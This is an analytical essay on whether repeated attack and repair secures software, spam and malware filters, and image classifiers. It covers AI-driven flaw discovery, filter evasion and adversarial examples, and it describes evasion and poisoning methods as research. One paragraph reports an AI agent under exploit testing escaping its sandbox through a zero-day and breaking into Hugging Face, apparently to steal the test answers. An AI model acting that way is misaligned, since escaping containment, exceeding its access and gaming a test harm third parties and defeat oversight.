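In the first case the yearly count returns to its starting level, but the pool has shrunk from 500 flaws to 50, so a return to the old number of patches would not mean that the search had no effect. In the second case the pool settles at 100, only a fifth of its original size. New code can bring the pool back to its original size only if the supply of new flaws grows by as large a factor as the rate of discovery.

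Some evidence suggests that young software is refilling the pool of flaws. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that a security firm found dozens of flaws in programs built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard from November 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of the others remained unfixed. Mozilla wants to prevent new flaws by having AI check each change to Firefox as programmers submit it. This would reduce n, while scanning old files increases r.

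If developers could repair only 120 flaws a year in the first case, a backlog would grow for almost two years, reach about 250 known, unrepaired flaws, and take more than six years to clear. The number of patches would stay at 120 a year for a long time, with no sharp peak, even though discoveries had peaked on the first day.

Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, is the most optimistic about the long run. His best guess is that Mythos and earlier tools have found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code Mythos reviewed, so no later model will find as many old flaws again. His main reason is that severe flaws tend to be simple once somebody reads the right code, and in most programs nobody had looked. He names use-after-free errors as one exception. AI can find many of these, since at least five of the 12 bug reports that Mozilla published describe them. But curl's September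 flaw was also a use-after-free, and it surfaced only after repeated scans.

Chauvin also explains why a wider search should favour defenders. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have not found. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each side independently finds 2 per cent of them. Attackers find 20, and on average defenders have found fewer than one of those, so attackers can use nearly all of them. If defenders find 75 per cent while attackers still find 2 per cent, attackers can use only about five. But if attackers also find 75 per cent, and the two sides' finds are still independent, attackers can use about 188, more than at the start.

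Defenders therefore gain only if they search first or if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Glasswing gave defenders a head start of several weeks, and Chauvin expects both sides to find many of the same flaws when they use the same model. But Aisle's results in curl suggest that different systems can find quite different flaws, which would leave attackers more to exploit.

### Patches that help attackers

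A patch reveals where a flaw was, and Schneier warned in September that AI models are good at working backwards from a patch to an exploit. Attackers may therefore start using a flaw as soon as the update appears. AI can sometimes find an exploit without the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who had heard only a rumour of a flaw in open-source software. His AI agents found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public fix was available.

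Anthropic has responded by giving developers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. It had usually waited 90 days after reporting a flaw, but its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the new deadlines apply from 2027, and Anthropic shortened them because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw.

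A higher chance of rediscovery weakens Rescorla's 2004 argument against reporting flaws. If that chance is 0.5, his formula favours publishing a flaw whenever secret attacks would do more damage than publication. If it is 0.8, the formula favours publishing whenever secret attacks would do more than a quarter of the damage that publication would. But faster exploits also increase the damage from publication, because attackers can strike before owners install the update. A shorter disclosure deadline helps only if repair and installation also become faster.

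curl has accepted more of this risk because its developers are overloaded. Since 26 October it has asked researchers to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that more people can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers a slightly longer opportunity, and curl still handles serious flaws in private.

Chauvin notes that some systems, such as industrial equipment and household devices, never receive the repair. Schneier's blog describes a related case in US elections. Researchers had published a flaw in certain ballot scanners that lets someone work out the order in which people voted. Nearly four years later, a person gave a coding agent the original paper and two sets of publicly available election records, and used the flaw to analyse voting in Georgia's May 2026 primary. He did this without touching a machine or breaking into a network. AI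 had made a known, unrepaired flaw easier to use.

### Attacks in 2026

Attacks did not increase nearly as fast as patches. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was creating "larger haystacks" without finding more needles. Microsoft fixed 13 times as many flaws in November as in March, but in each month in the table, it knew of at most two that attackers were already using. In February, before the surge, it had known of six. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic's researchers and models and has seen attackers exploit two of them.

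These figures probably understate the danger. They count only attacks that somebody noticed, and Microsoft's monthly count stops on the day the patch comes out. Rapid7 reports that the US government added several of the flaws Microsoft fixed in May to its list of exploited vulnerabilities within days of their publication. A low count also does not prove that the flaws were harmless, because defenders may have found them first, as Glasswing intended.

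That summer, OpenAI was testing an AI agent on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting vulnerabilities. The agent used a zero-day in network software to escape from its test environment. It then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the exercises. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agent took between 9 and 13 July. The agent read five datasets that seemed to be related to the test, and Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered or read other customers' models or data. Schneier compared the episode to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped its author's control.

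Criminals are trying to use the same abilities. On its *Security* page in September, Anthropic announced a report on operations it had disrupted over the previous eight months, in which attackers had tried to use Claude maliciously.

Many attacks would continue even if the number of software flaws fell sharply. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found that intruders got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20 per cent of cases, by using stolen or misused passwords in 22 per cent and by phishing in 16 per cent. They also cite Google's count of 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, that count should eventually fall, whatever happens to the number of patches.

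## Spam and malware filters

Spam filters were among the first machine learning systems that people could make money by defeating. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) dates the first papers on Bayesian spam filtering to 1998, so spammers and filter makers have had almost three decades to adapt to each other. Malware detectors, which judge whether a program is harmful, face the same kind of opponent. If repeated attacks make machine learning secure, the improvement should appear first in these filters and detectors.

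### How a statistical filter scores a message

Early filters followed rules that people wrote by hand. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a rule that blocked every email containing the word "click", which caught 79.7 per cent of the spam but also 1.2 per cent of the legitimate mail. Graham spent about six months on such rules before trying a filter that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones.

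The filter first gives each word a spam probability. Suppose a word occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail. Its rate in spam is 200/4,000, or 0.05. Graham doubled the legitimate count to reduce the risk of blocking real mail, so its rate in legitimate mail is 20/4,000, or 0.005. The word's spam probability is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. The filter keeps every word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

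When a message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ))

Graham treated a message as spam if its estimated probability of being spam was above 0.9. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail.

The formula counts words that suggest a message is legitimate as well as words that suggest it is spam, and a spammer can add legitimate-looking words. The table uses word probabilities from Graham's own mail and starts with a message that has only two telling words.

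| Telling words in the message | Spam probability |
|---|---|
| promotion (0.99), prices (0.94) | 99.9% |
| the same, plus programming (0.05) | 98.8% |
| the same, plus example (0.03) | 73% |
| the same, plus describe (0.01) | 3% |

The second added word takes the message below the threshold, although the sales pitch is the same. A real spam message with a dozen words typical of spam would need more padding.

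Graham expected this to be difficult in practice because innocent words differ from person to person. One spam got through his filter because it happened to mention several programming languages and a friend's surname. A spammer writing to a million strangers can't choose such words for each of them. Early tests partly supported him. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports a test in which adding random or merely common words did not work. But Lowd and Meek found that spammers could do much better with words typical of legitimate email. Without any feedback from the filter, spammers could use these words to get half of the blocked spam past either of two types of statistical filter.

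### The first formal model

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game. The filter adds up the evidence from each word and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest penalty, and makes them only if the penalty is less than the value of delivery. In the experiments, a delivered spam was worth 20 points and each added word subtracted one, so the spammer could add up to 20 words.

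The filter can then plan for this. When it sees an innocent-looking message x′, it works out which spam messages x the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would change into x′

A spam message that needed no change, or wasn't worth changing, is counted in its original form. Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list.

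| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Under attack, the ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The prepared filter did about as well against added words as the ordinary one did with no attack, but it had an unrealistic advantage because each side knew the other's costs and the filter knew the spammer's exact method.

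Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammers and the filter adapt in turn, and the game never settled. When spammers used a word heavily, the filter came to treat it as a sign of spam, so they dropped it. The word then appeared mostly in legitimate mail, the filter came to treat it as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammers went back to it. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. A patched length check in OpenSSL stays patched, but each repair to this filter undid an earlier one. The short proof about covering every attack in turn assumed that no repair is ever lost, but this filter lost one every other round.

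### What operators added around the classifier

Mail providers escaped this loop mainly by using evidence that a spammer can't change by editing the text, such as authentication. A domain's owner can publish a list of the machines allowed to send its mail (SPF) and attach a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, checks that these match the address the reader sees. Spammers can authenticate their own domains, but the provider can then track each domain's behaviour. According to Leave Me Alone, an unsubscribing service, Google advises senders to keep spam complaints below 0.1 per cent and to avoid reaching 0.3 per cent.

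When spammers moved their text into images, filters began to scan images for text. This gave attackers another component to fool. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (2022) that phishers have blurred and distorted lettering for decades to defeat it.

Operators also limit how often an attacker can try. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter, and showed that a spammer can learn enough to evade a simple one by sending it a reasonable number of test messages. Facebook's defence against spam makes such testing difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, describe four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users, such as posting very fast. Only the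 fourth judges the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Spammers can't easily slow down to look normal, because each post earns so little that they need to send many.

Finally, operators keep retraining their filters. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, criticised researchers for treating spam as a fixed problem when real spam keeps changing. Graham thought learning filters would cope because they "evolve with the spam". If spammers misspell a word to hide it, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the word was, since hardly anyone else writes it that way. But retraining lets attackers influence what the filter learns. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the training messages can fill them with ordinary words and make a simple filter block so much real mail that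 its owner turns it off. One countermeasure, described by Virus Bulletin, is to count words as neutral if an attacker could easily guess them.

### Mail filtering now

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. These figures imply that at most about 14 million unwanted messages a day get through. Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users in December 2024, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so the average user would see one about every six months. Many people will find that hard to believe. Google is measuring its own product, and it can count a missed message only if something later reveals it, such as a user's report.

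Graham hoped that good filters would make spam unprofitable and that "the spammers will actually stop sending it". They still send 10 million messages a minute. Graham estimated the response rate at 15 per million at best, but sending is so cheap that a much lower rate may still be profitable.

Language models now help both spammers and filters. A spammer can use one to write a fluent, different message to every recipient, which weakens filters that look for copies or clumsy phrasing. Graham predicted a crude version of this in 2002, with spammers filling in templates to make each message unique. An AI-written message still needs a link or a request, a sender with a reputation, and usually a large mailing, so filters can still use those signals. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that a language model trained on spam, phishing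 and malware helped Gmail block 20 per cent more spam and review 1,000 times more user reports each day. A filter that already stops 99.9 per cent of spam can't stop 20 per cent more of the same mail, so either the amount of spam had grown or the two figures count different things. Google also says users reported 35 per cent fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. None of these figures separates AI-written spam from the rest, so they can't show whether it gets through more often.

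### Malware detectors and the passage of time

Some malware detectors examine a file before it runs, and others watch what a program does. Both kinds learn from past examples and lose accuracy as malware and ordinary software change. Researchers call this change concept drift. Google says that 63 per cent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

Drift makes it easy to overestimate a detector. If researchers shuffle several years of samples and train on a random half, the detector learns from malware that appeared after some of the files in the test. For a fair test, researchers should train the detector only on older samples and test it on newer ones.

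*Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) includes a small test of this kind on public records from Windows computers. The detector learned normal activity from records of 16 September. It raised no false alarms on other records from the same period, but a week later it flagged between 5 and 24 per cent of harmless events. Luo attributes the increase to drift, but false alarms were highest on the first of the three test days and lowest on the last, so differences between machines or in the day's work probably mattered too. The detector caught about 82 per cent of attack activity on the first day and between 23 and 42 per cent on the third, when the attackers were also behaving most like ordinary users.

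### An adaptive program against a behavioural detector

Luo's main experiment tested what happens when malware and its detector respond to each other. Most earlier studies let malware adapt to a detector that never changed. Luo built a small program that copies files, survives restarts and varies its own behaviour. On an isolated machine, four security products running together, including Microsoft Defender, failed to detect it.

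Luo's detector learns which events normally follow one another on a computer and how they are spaced in time. Ordinary programs work in bursts with long gaps, while the malware acted at fairly even intervals. The standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean, which is lower when the intervals are more even, was above 1.5 for about 95 per cent of ordinary processes and 0.31 for the malware's pauses. The detector flagged 93 per cent of the malware's events. After 20 minutes of calibration on a new machine, it wrongly flagged 3.84 per cent of harmless events, which would be 384 false alarms a day on a computer that logs 10,000 events a day. With every layer switched on, it flagged 24.7 per cent of harmless events.

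The detector relied mainly on the timing test, and Luo showed that the malware could evade it by making its intervals more irregular without slowing down on average. The detector could still catch the malware by counting unusual events over a longer period, if the malware was active enough to produce them.

Luo then tested variants of the malware against a defence that shut down whatever it found. The defence shut down all nine variants in one round. Luo later let the variants pause for longer and install themselves in ordinary folders instead of hidden ones. One of the eight variants in that round survived all three of its ten-minute runs, finished its tasks and went undetected in six searches.

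Luo argues that defenders have the advantage in the long run, because they can train on stored records while malware must risk exposure to learn anything. That may be right, but the completed rounds end with the malware ahead, and the planned countermeasure is untested. One person also built both the malware and the defense, so the results may reflect these two programs more than malware in general.

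### What real attackers do

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning often assume that the attacker computes gradients, using the model's own mathematics to find the small changes to an input that will mislead it most. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely do this. Of the 88 papers they reviewed from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63 per cent used images for their tests, because adversarial examples are easiest to study there, and only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

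Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages among the 9,174 pages that a commercial detector marked as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left the logo out. Nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient, though the researchers say they could not be certain. The sample contains only pages marked as uncertain, so it excludes any phishing page that the detector classified as legitimate.

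Two contests show that simple methods can work well for both defenders and attackers. In 2020, entrants built malware detectors that had to catch at least 90 per cent of malware with at most 1 per cent false alarms. The best detector stopped 77 per cent of the samples attackers then submitted, partly by checking whether someone was probing it. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding each one inside another program.

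In 2021, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but fooled seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, sent only 320 queries but did not finish until day 42. One person working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team sent 9,982, mostly by automation. A limit on queries would have stopped the fourth team long before the experts, so it makes an attack harder by requiring skilled labour.

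Apruzzese and colleagues attribute attackers' preference for simple tricks to cost. The head of AI at the security company Sophos told researchers in 2022 that he saw little reason to prioritize gradient-based attacks when plenty of more common ones already got past detection. Later evidence is consistent with the cost explanation but does not test it directly. Luo wrote in 2026 that no one had seen self-adapting malware succeed on a large scale and that people still ran the most capable intrusions. Verizon's 2025 report listed stolen passwords as the most common way in, and using them requires no mathematics. But a successful gradient-based attack might look like any other attack that a filter missed, and the cost explanation could weaken as AI models take over more of the skilled work.

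### A mature service with an immature classifier

Mail filtering has matured in two of the senses that apply to ordinary software. Attacks cost more, since a spammer now needs accounts, domains and machines without a bad reputation, and operators respond quickly. This is partly because attackers' tricks showed operators which signals to add. The classifiers themselves have improved much less. In 2004, adding twenty words to a spam message defeated one, and in a 2020 contest, attackers beat every malware detector by wrapping one program in another.

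Gmail can tolerate this weakness because Google runs the filter centrally and can change it for everyone at once, hide the reasons for its decisions and cut off a sender who keeps experimenting. Makers of security software that runs on customers' computers have less control, because an attacker can install a copy and test against it privately for as long as necessary, much as Luo did with the four products. Mistakes by this software also do more harm, since one missed malicious program can be enough to encrypt a hospital's files, while a missed advertisement wastes a few seconds of someone's time.

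## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

Researchers have attacked image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck", more than almost any other machine learning system, and have written thousands of papers on how to defend them. If repeated attack and repair were enough to secure a trained model, image classifiers should be secure by now.

### Changes too small to see

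In 2013 two groups showed how to fool a trained classifier with a small, calculated change to its input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first presented in 2013. They limited how far a file could move from the original, then altered it step by step in the direction that most reduced the detector's maliciousness score. An attacker who cannot see inside the detector can train a substitute on similar files and attack that instead.

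Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked networks that recognise pictures and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Let x be a picture, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the category that the network chooses. They searched for the smallest change r that makes the network choose a particular wrong category l:

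minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The search succeeded on every picture tested. One network labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals.

Random noise did much less harm than calculated changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Calculated changes about a sixteenth as large made it misclassify every digit. Other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples, also misclassified many of the pictures altered this way.

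Most later research fixes the size of the change in advance. A common rule lets the attacker add any change δ that moves no pixel value by more than ε:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, with ε = 8/255. Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker change each value by up to 8. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit.

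### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a very simple classifier. It multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Suppose an attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the total down. If the average size of a weight is m, the total falls by

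ε × m × n

No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of pixels. The table uses ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.01. For comparison, the last column gives the typical effect of moving each pixel up or down by ε at random.

| Picture | Pixel values | Effect of the calculated change | Typical effect of a random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
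| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 |

Random changes mostly cancel out, so their effect grows only with the square root of the number of values in the picture. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a calculated change is about 55 times as effective as a random one of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although people could still read the digits. For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel affects the network's error. Changing every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error takes a single step and often fools the network.

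The explanation is incomplete because real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they behave less linearly in the direction of such an attack than in a random direction. The example still shows why a classifier with thousands of inputs can be very sensitive to changes that nobody notices.

### Three rounds of broken defences

Some early defences tried to detect altered pictures and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector and got past all ten. Five of the detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten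 digits.

Other defences seemed to stop even strong attacks because they made the gradient useless, an effect researchers call gradient masking. A search that follows the gradient then fails, but the harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can find them by searching another way.

Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient, then tested the resulting pictures on the classifier with its original encoding.

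Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, leaving out those that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The table shows four of the seven. The defences were tested on different images and under different limits, so the rows are not comparable.

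| Defence | Why it seemed to work | How the attack got round it | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | Steps hide the gradient | Smooth ramp in place of the steps | 80% → 30% |
| Cleaning the picture with an image-generating network | The gradient vanishes in a long calculation | Approximate gradient | 46% → 9% |
| Rebuilding the picture from patches of clean ones | Steps and random choices | Approximate gradient, averaged over many random choices | over 60% → 0% |
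| Random resizing and padding | One random choice misleads the attacker | Average over many random choices | 33% → 0% |

The designers of random resizing had considered an attack that averages over many random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that designers can check for. One is that an attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than one who can. Another is that an attacker who may change a picture without limit sometimes fails. The published results for thermometer encoding showed the first sign, but its designers did not recognise it. Accuracy was 80 per cent under their attack with full access to the network, and only 67 per cent on pictures made to fool a different network.

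Designers had commonly failed to test their defences with a strong adaptive attack, one built for the particular defence. Almost no designers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Designers had often reused an attack written for another defence without adjusting it to their own.

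Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, so the result does not give a failure rate for all defences. But the designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply. The attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried, and they used only known techniques. In slides for a later talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini quotes a reviewer who considered this a weakness of the paper. By 2020, breaking a new defence no longer required a new idea, as it often had in the early years.

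### Why one repair does not protect nearby inputs

A trained classifier has no faulty line of code to rewrite. Its developer can add an altered picture to the training data with the correct label, but a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and each can take up to 17 values within the usual limit on alterations. That allows up to 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, versions of a single picture, far too many to correct one by one.

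Correcting one harmful version of a picture need not affect the others, because they can lie far apart. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) searched for harmful changes from many random starting points around the same picture, up to 100,000 for some pictures. They found many separate peaks, which are changes that did more harm than any slight variation on them. The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the limit on the size of the change, and the directions to them from the original picture were nearly at right angles.

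One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested was a network that its designers had retrained to recognise adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 per cent of new examples made in the same way from the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the changes to the images had to be only 10 per cent larger on average than for the original network.

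### What lasted

Retraining works much better if the developer generates new attacks after each adjustment. This is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues expressed as two nested problems:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's internal numbers, y is the correct category, L measures the error, and E is the average over the training pictures. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the change that causes the largest error, and the developer solves the outer problem by adjusting the network to make that error small. In practice, the computer takes a batch of pictures, attacks each one in several small steps, adjusts the network to classify the altered pictures correctly, and repeats this with the next batch.

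In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training with one-step attacks. It cut errors on attacked digits from 89 to 18 per cent, while training on random noise left them at about 86 to 90 per cent. Mądry and colleagues used stronger attacks and larger networks, and their network correctly classified 46 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues also attacked this defence and could not disprove the claims made for it. But adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and it does not guarantee that a better attack will fail.

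Certified defences do give a guarantee. In randomised smoothing, one of the methods that Carlini lists as having survived, the computer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all noisy copies would get that answer, no change with ‖δ‖₂ smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 the radius R is about 0.64. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 3 of the 255 steps for each value. More noise can give a larger radius but makes pictures harder to classify, and the method must classify many copies of each picture. In a 2022 talk, Carlini, in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, named certified robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as the result that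 had surprised him most.

Some guarantees come from the classifier's structure. *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) presents a malware detector in which extra behaviour can never make a program look more innocent. Attackers can add harmless actions to malware, much as spammers pad spam with innocent words. An ordinary detector caught fewer than 10 per cent of malicious programs after attackers had added three such actions to each. The new detector was immune to these additions, but it caught only 33 per cent of malware at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and the guarantee does not cover attackers who can change a program's existing behaviour.

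Standard attack suites have also remained in use. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, including one that does not use gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score models. RobustBench started because, after more than 3,000 papers, it was still unclear which defences worked. It restricts the types of model it accepts, since a fixed set of attacks can make some defences look stronger than they are, and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

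### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46 per cent in 2017 to about 71 per cent in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 74 per cent. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) listed a model with 75.28 per cent as the most robust on the leaderboard. That model is an adversarially trained network with an add-on from *MeanSparse* (2024). The add-on blocks small variations around the average of each internal signal.

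These gains took a lot of computing. Attacking each picture in ten steps makes a round of training take about nine times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million artificial pictures, 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains, using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They predicted from a range of smaller models that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

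They also estimated that people would score only about 90 per cent on the altered pictures, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but if its estimate is right, part of the remaining gap comes from a fault in the test, and the best model is about 15 points short of human performance instead of 25.

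Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The leading robust model classifies 93.6 per cent of them correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Some of the difference comes from the design of the networks. When Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust models were on average about 8 percentage points less accurate.

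### The comparison with cryptography before Shannon

Cryptography also went through a period of broken designs. Carlini points out in his 2022 slides that AES was "basically perfect" within about six years, whereas after a similar period undergraduates could still break newly published defences for classifiers. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, he asks whether research on adversarial examples resembles cryptography in the 1990s and answers that it is further behind. He compares it to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave the subject a mathematical definition of secrecy in the 1940s.

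His first reason is the comparison of tolerated attacks, which he also made in the Harvard lecture. The full version, which he credits to the computer scientist David Evans, includes systems security.

| Field | Attack success rate that counts as secure | Rate that counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^−128 | 2^−127 |
| Systems security | 2^−32, or 1 in 4 billion | 2^−20, or 1 in a million |
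| Machine learning | 2^−1, or 1 in 2 | 2^0, or every time |

On this scale, CIFAR-10 models improved from about 2^−0.9 in 2017 to 2^−2 in 2026, and the predicted ceiling of 90 per cent robust accuracy would be 2^−3.3. The comparison is loose, because a cryptographer's figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds, while robust accuracy is a share of pictures. But an attacker who needs only one success can try several pictures, and with five unrelated ones would succeed at least once about three times in four, even against the leading model.

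Carlini's second reason is that the field has no good definition of a small change. Two altered pictures can be equally far from the original under the usual formulas even though one looks the same as the original and the other looks obviously different. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it counts as a large change. A proof based on such a formula can be correct and still fail to cover changes that matter.

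Schneier is more hopeful in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*. He remembers cryptographers breaking new designs just as regularly in the 1990s, until "the science settled down", and expects the same to happen here. But cryptographers in the 1990s already agreed on what a secure cipher should do, while researchers on image classifiers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack, so I expect progress to be slower than it was for ciphers.

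### Who needs an invisible change?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues question whether this research is about security at all. One of them was Goodfellow, who had helped start it. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could see, and found no compelling example. Papers often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but that attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video to avoid detection, because viewers will tolerate this. Spammers and malware authors write their material from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

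The phishing pages with blurred or cropped logos support this view, since simple tricks were enough for real attackers. A company that doesn't expect attackers to make invisible changes to images would gain little from a robust model and lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. Pressure on image classifiers has therefore come mostly from academic researchers, and Carlini asked in his 2022 slides, "Who even is the adversary here?" Few owners had a reason to fix their models.

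But academic pressure was enough to produce AES, so the lack of criminals cannot be the whole explanation. Invisible changes are also easier to defend against than real attacks. A defender who cannot stop changes of 8 steps in 255 to pixel values is unlikely to stop an attacker who can change anything.

### Better tests, slower defences

Testing has continued to improve. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that checks a model for masked gradients before attacking it, then measures its robustness under several definitions of a small input change, because a model that resists one kind of change may fail on another. Researchers still disagree about how much of this testing can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be, while RobustBench's organisers think a standard suite of attacks is accurate in most cases if they restrict which models can enter.

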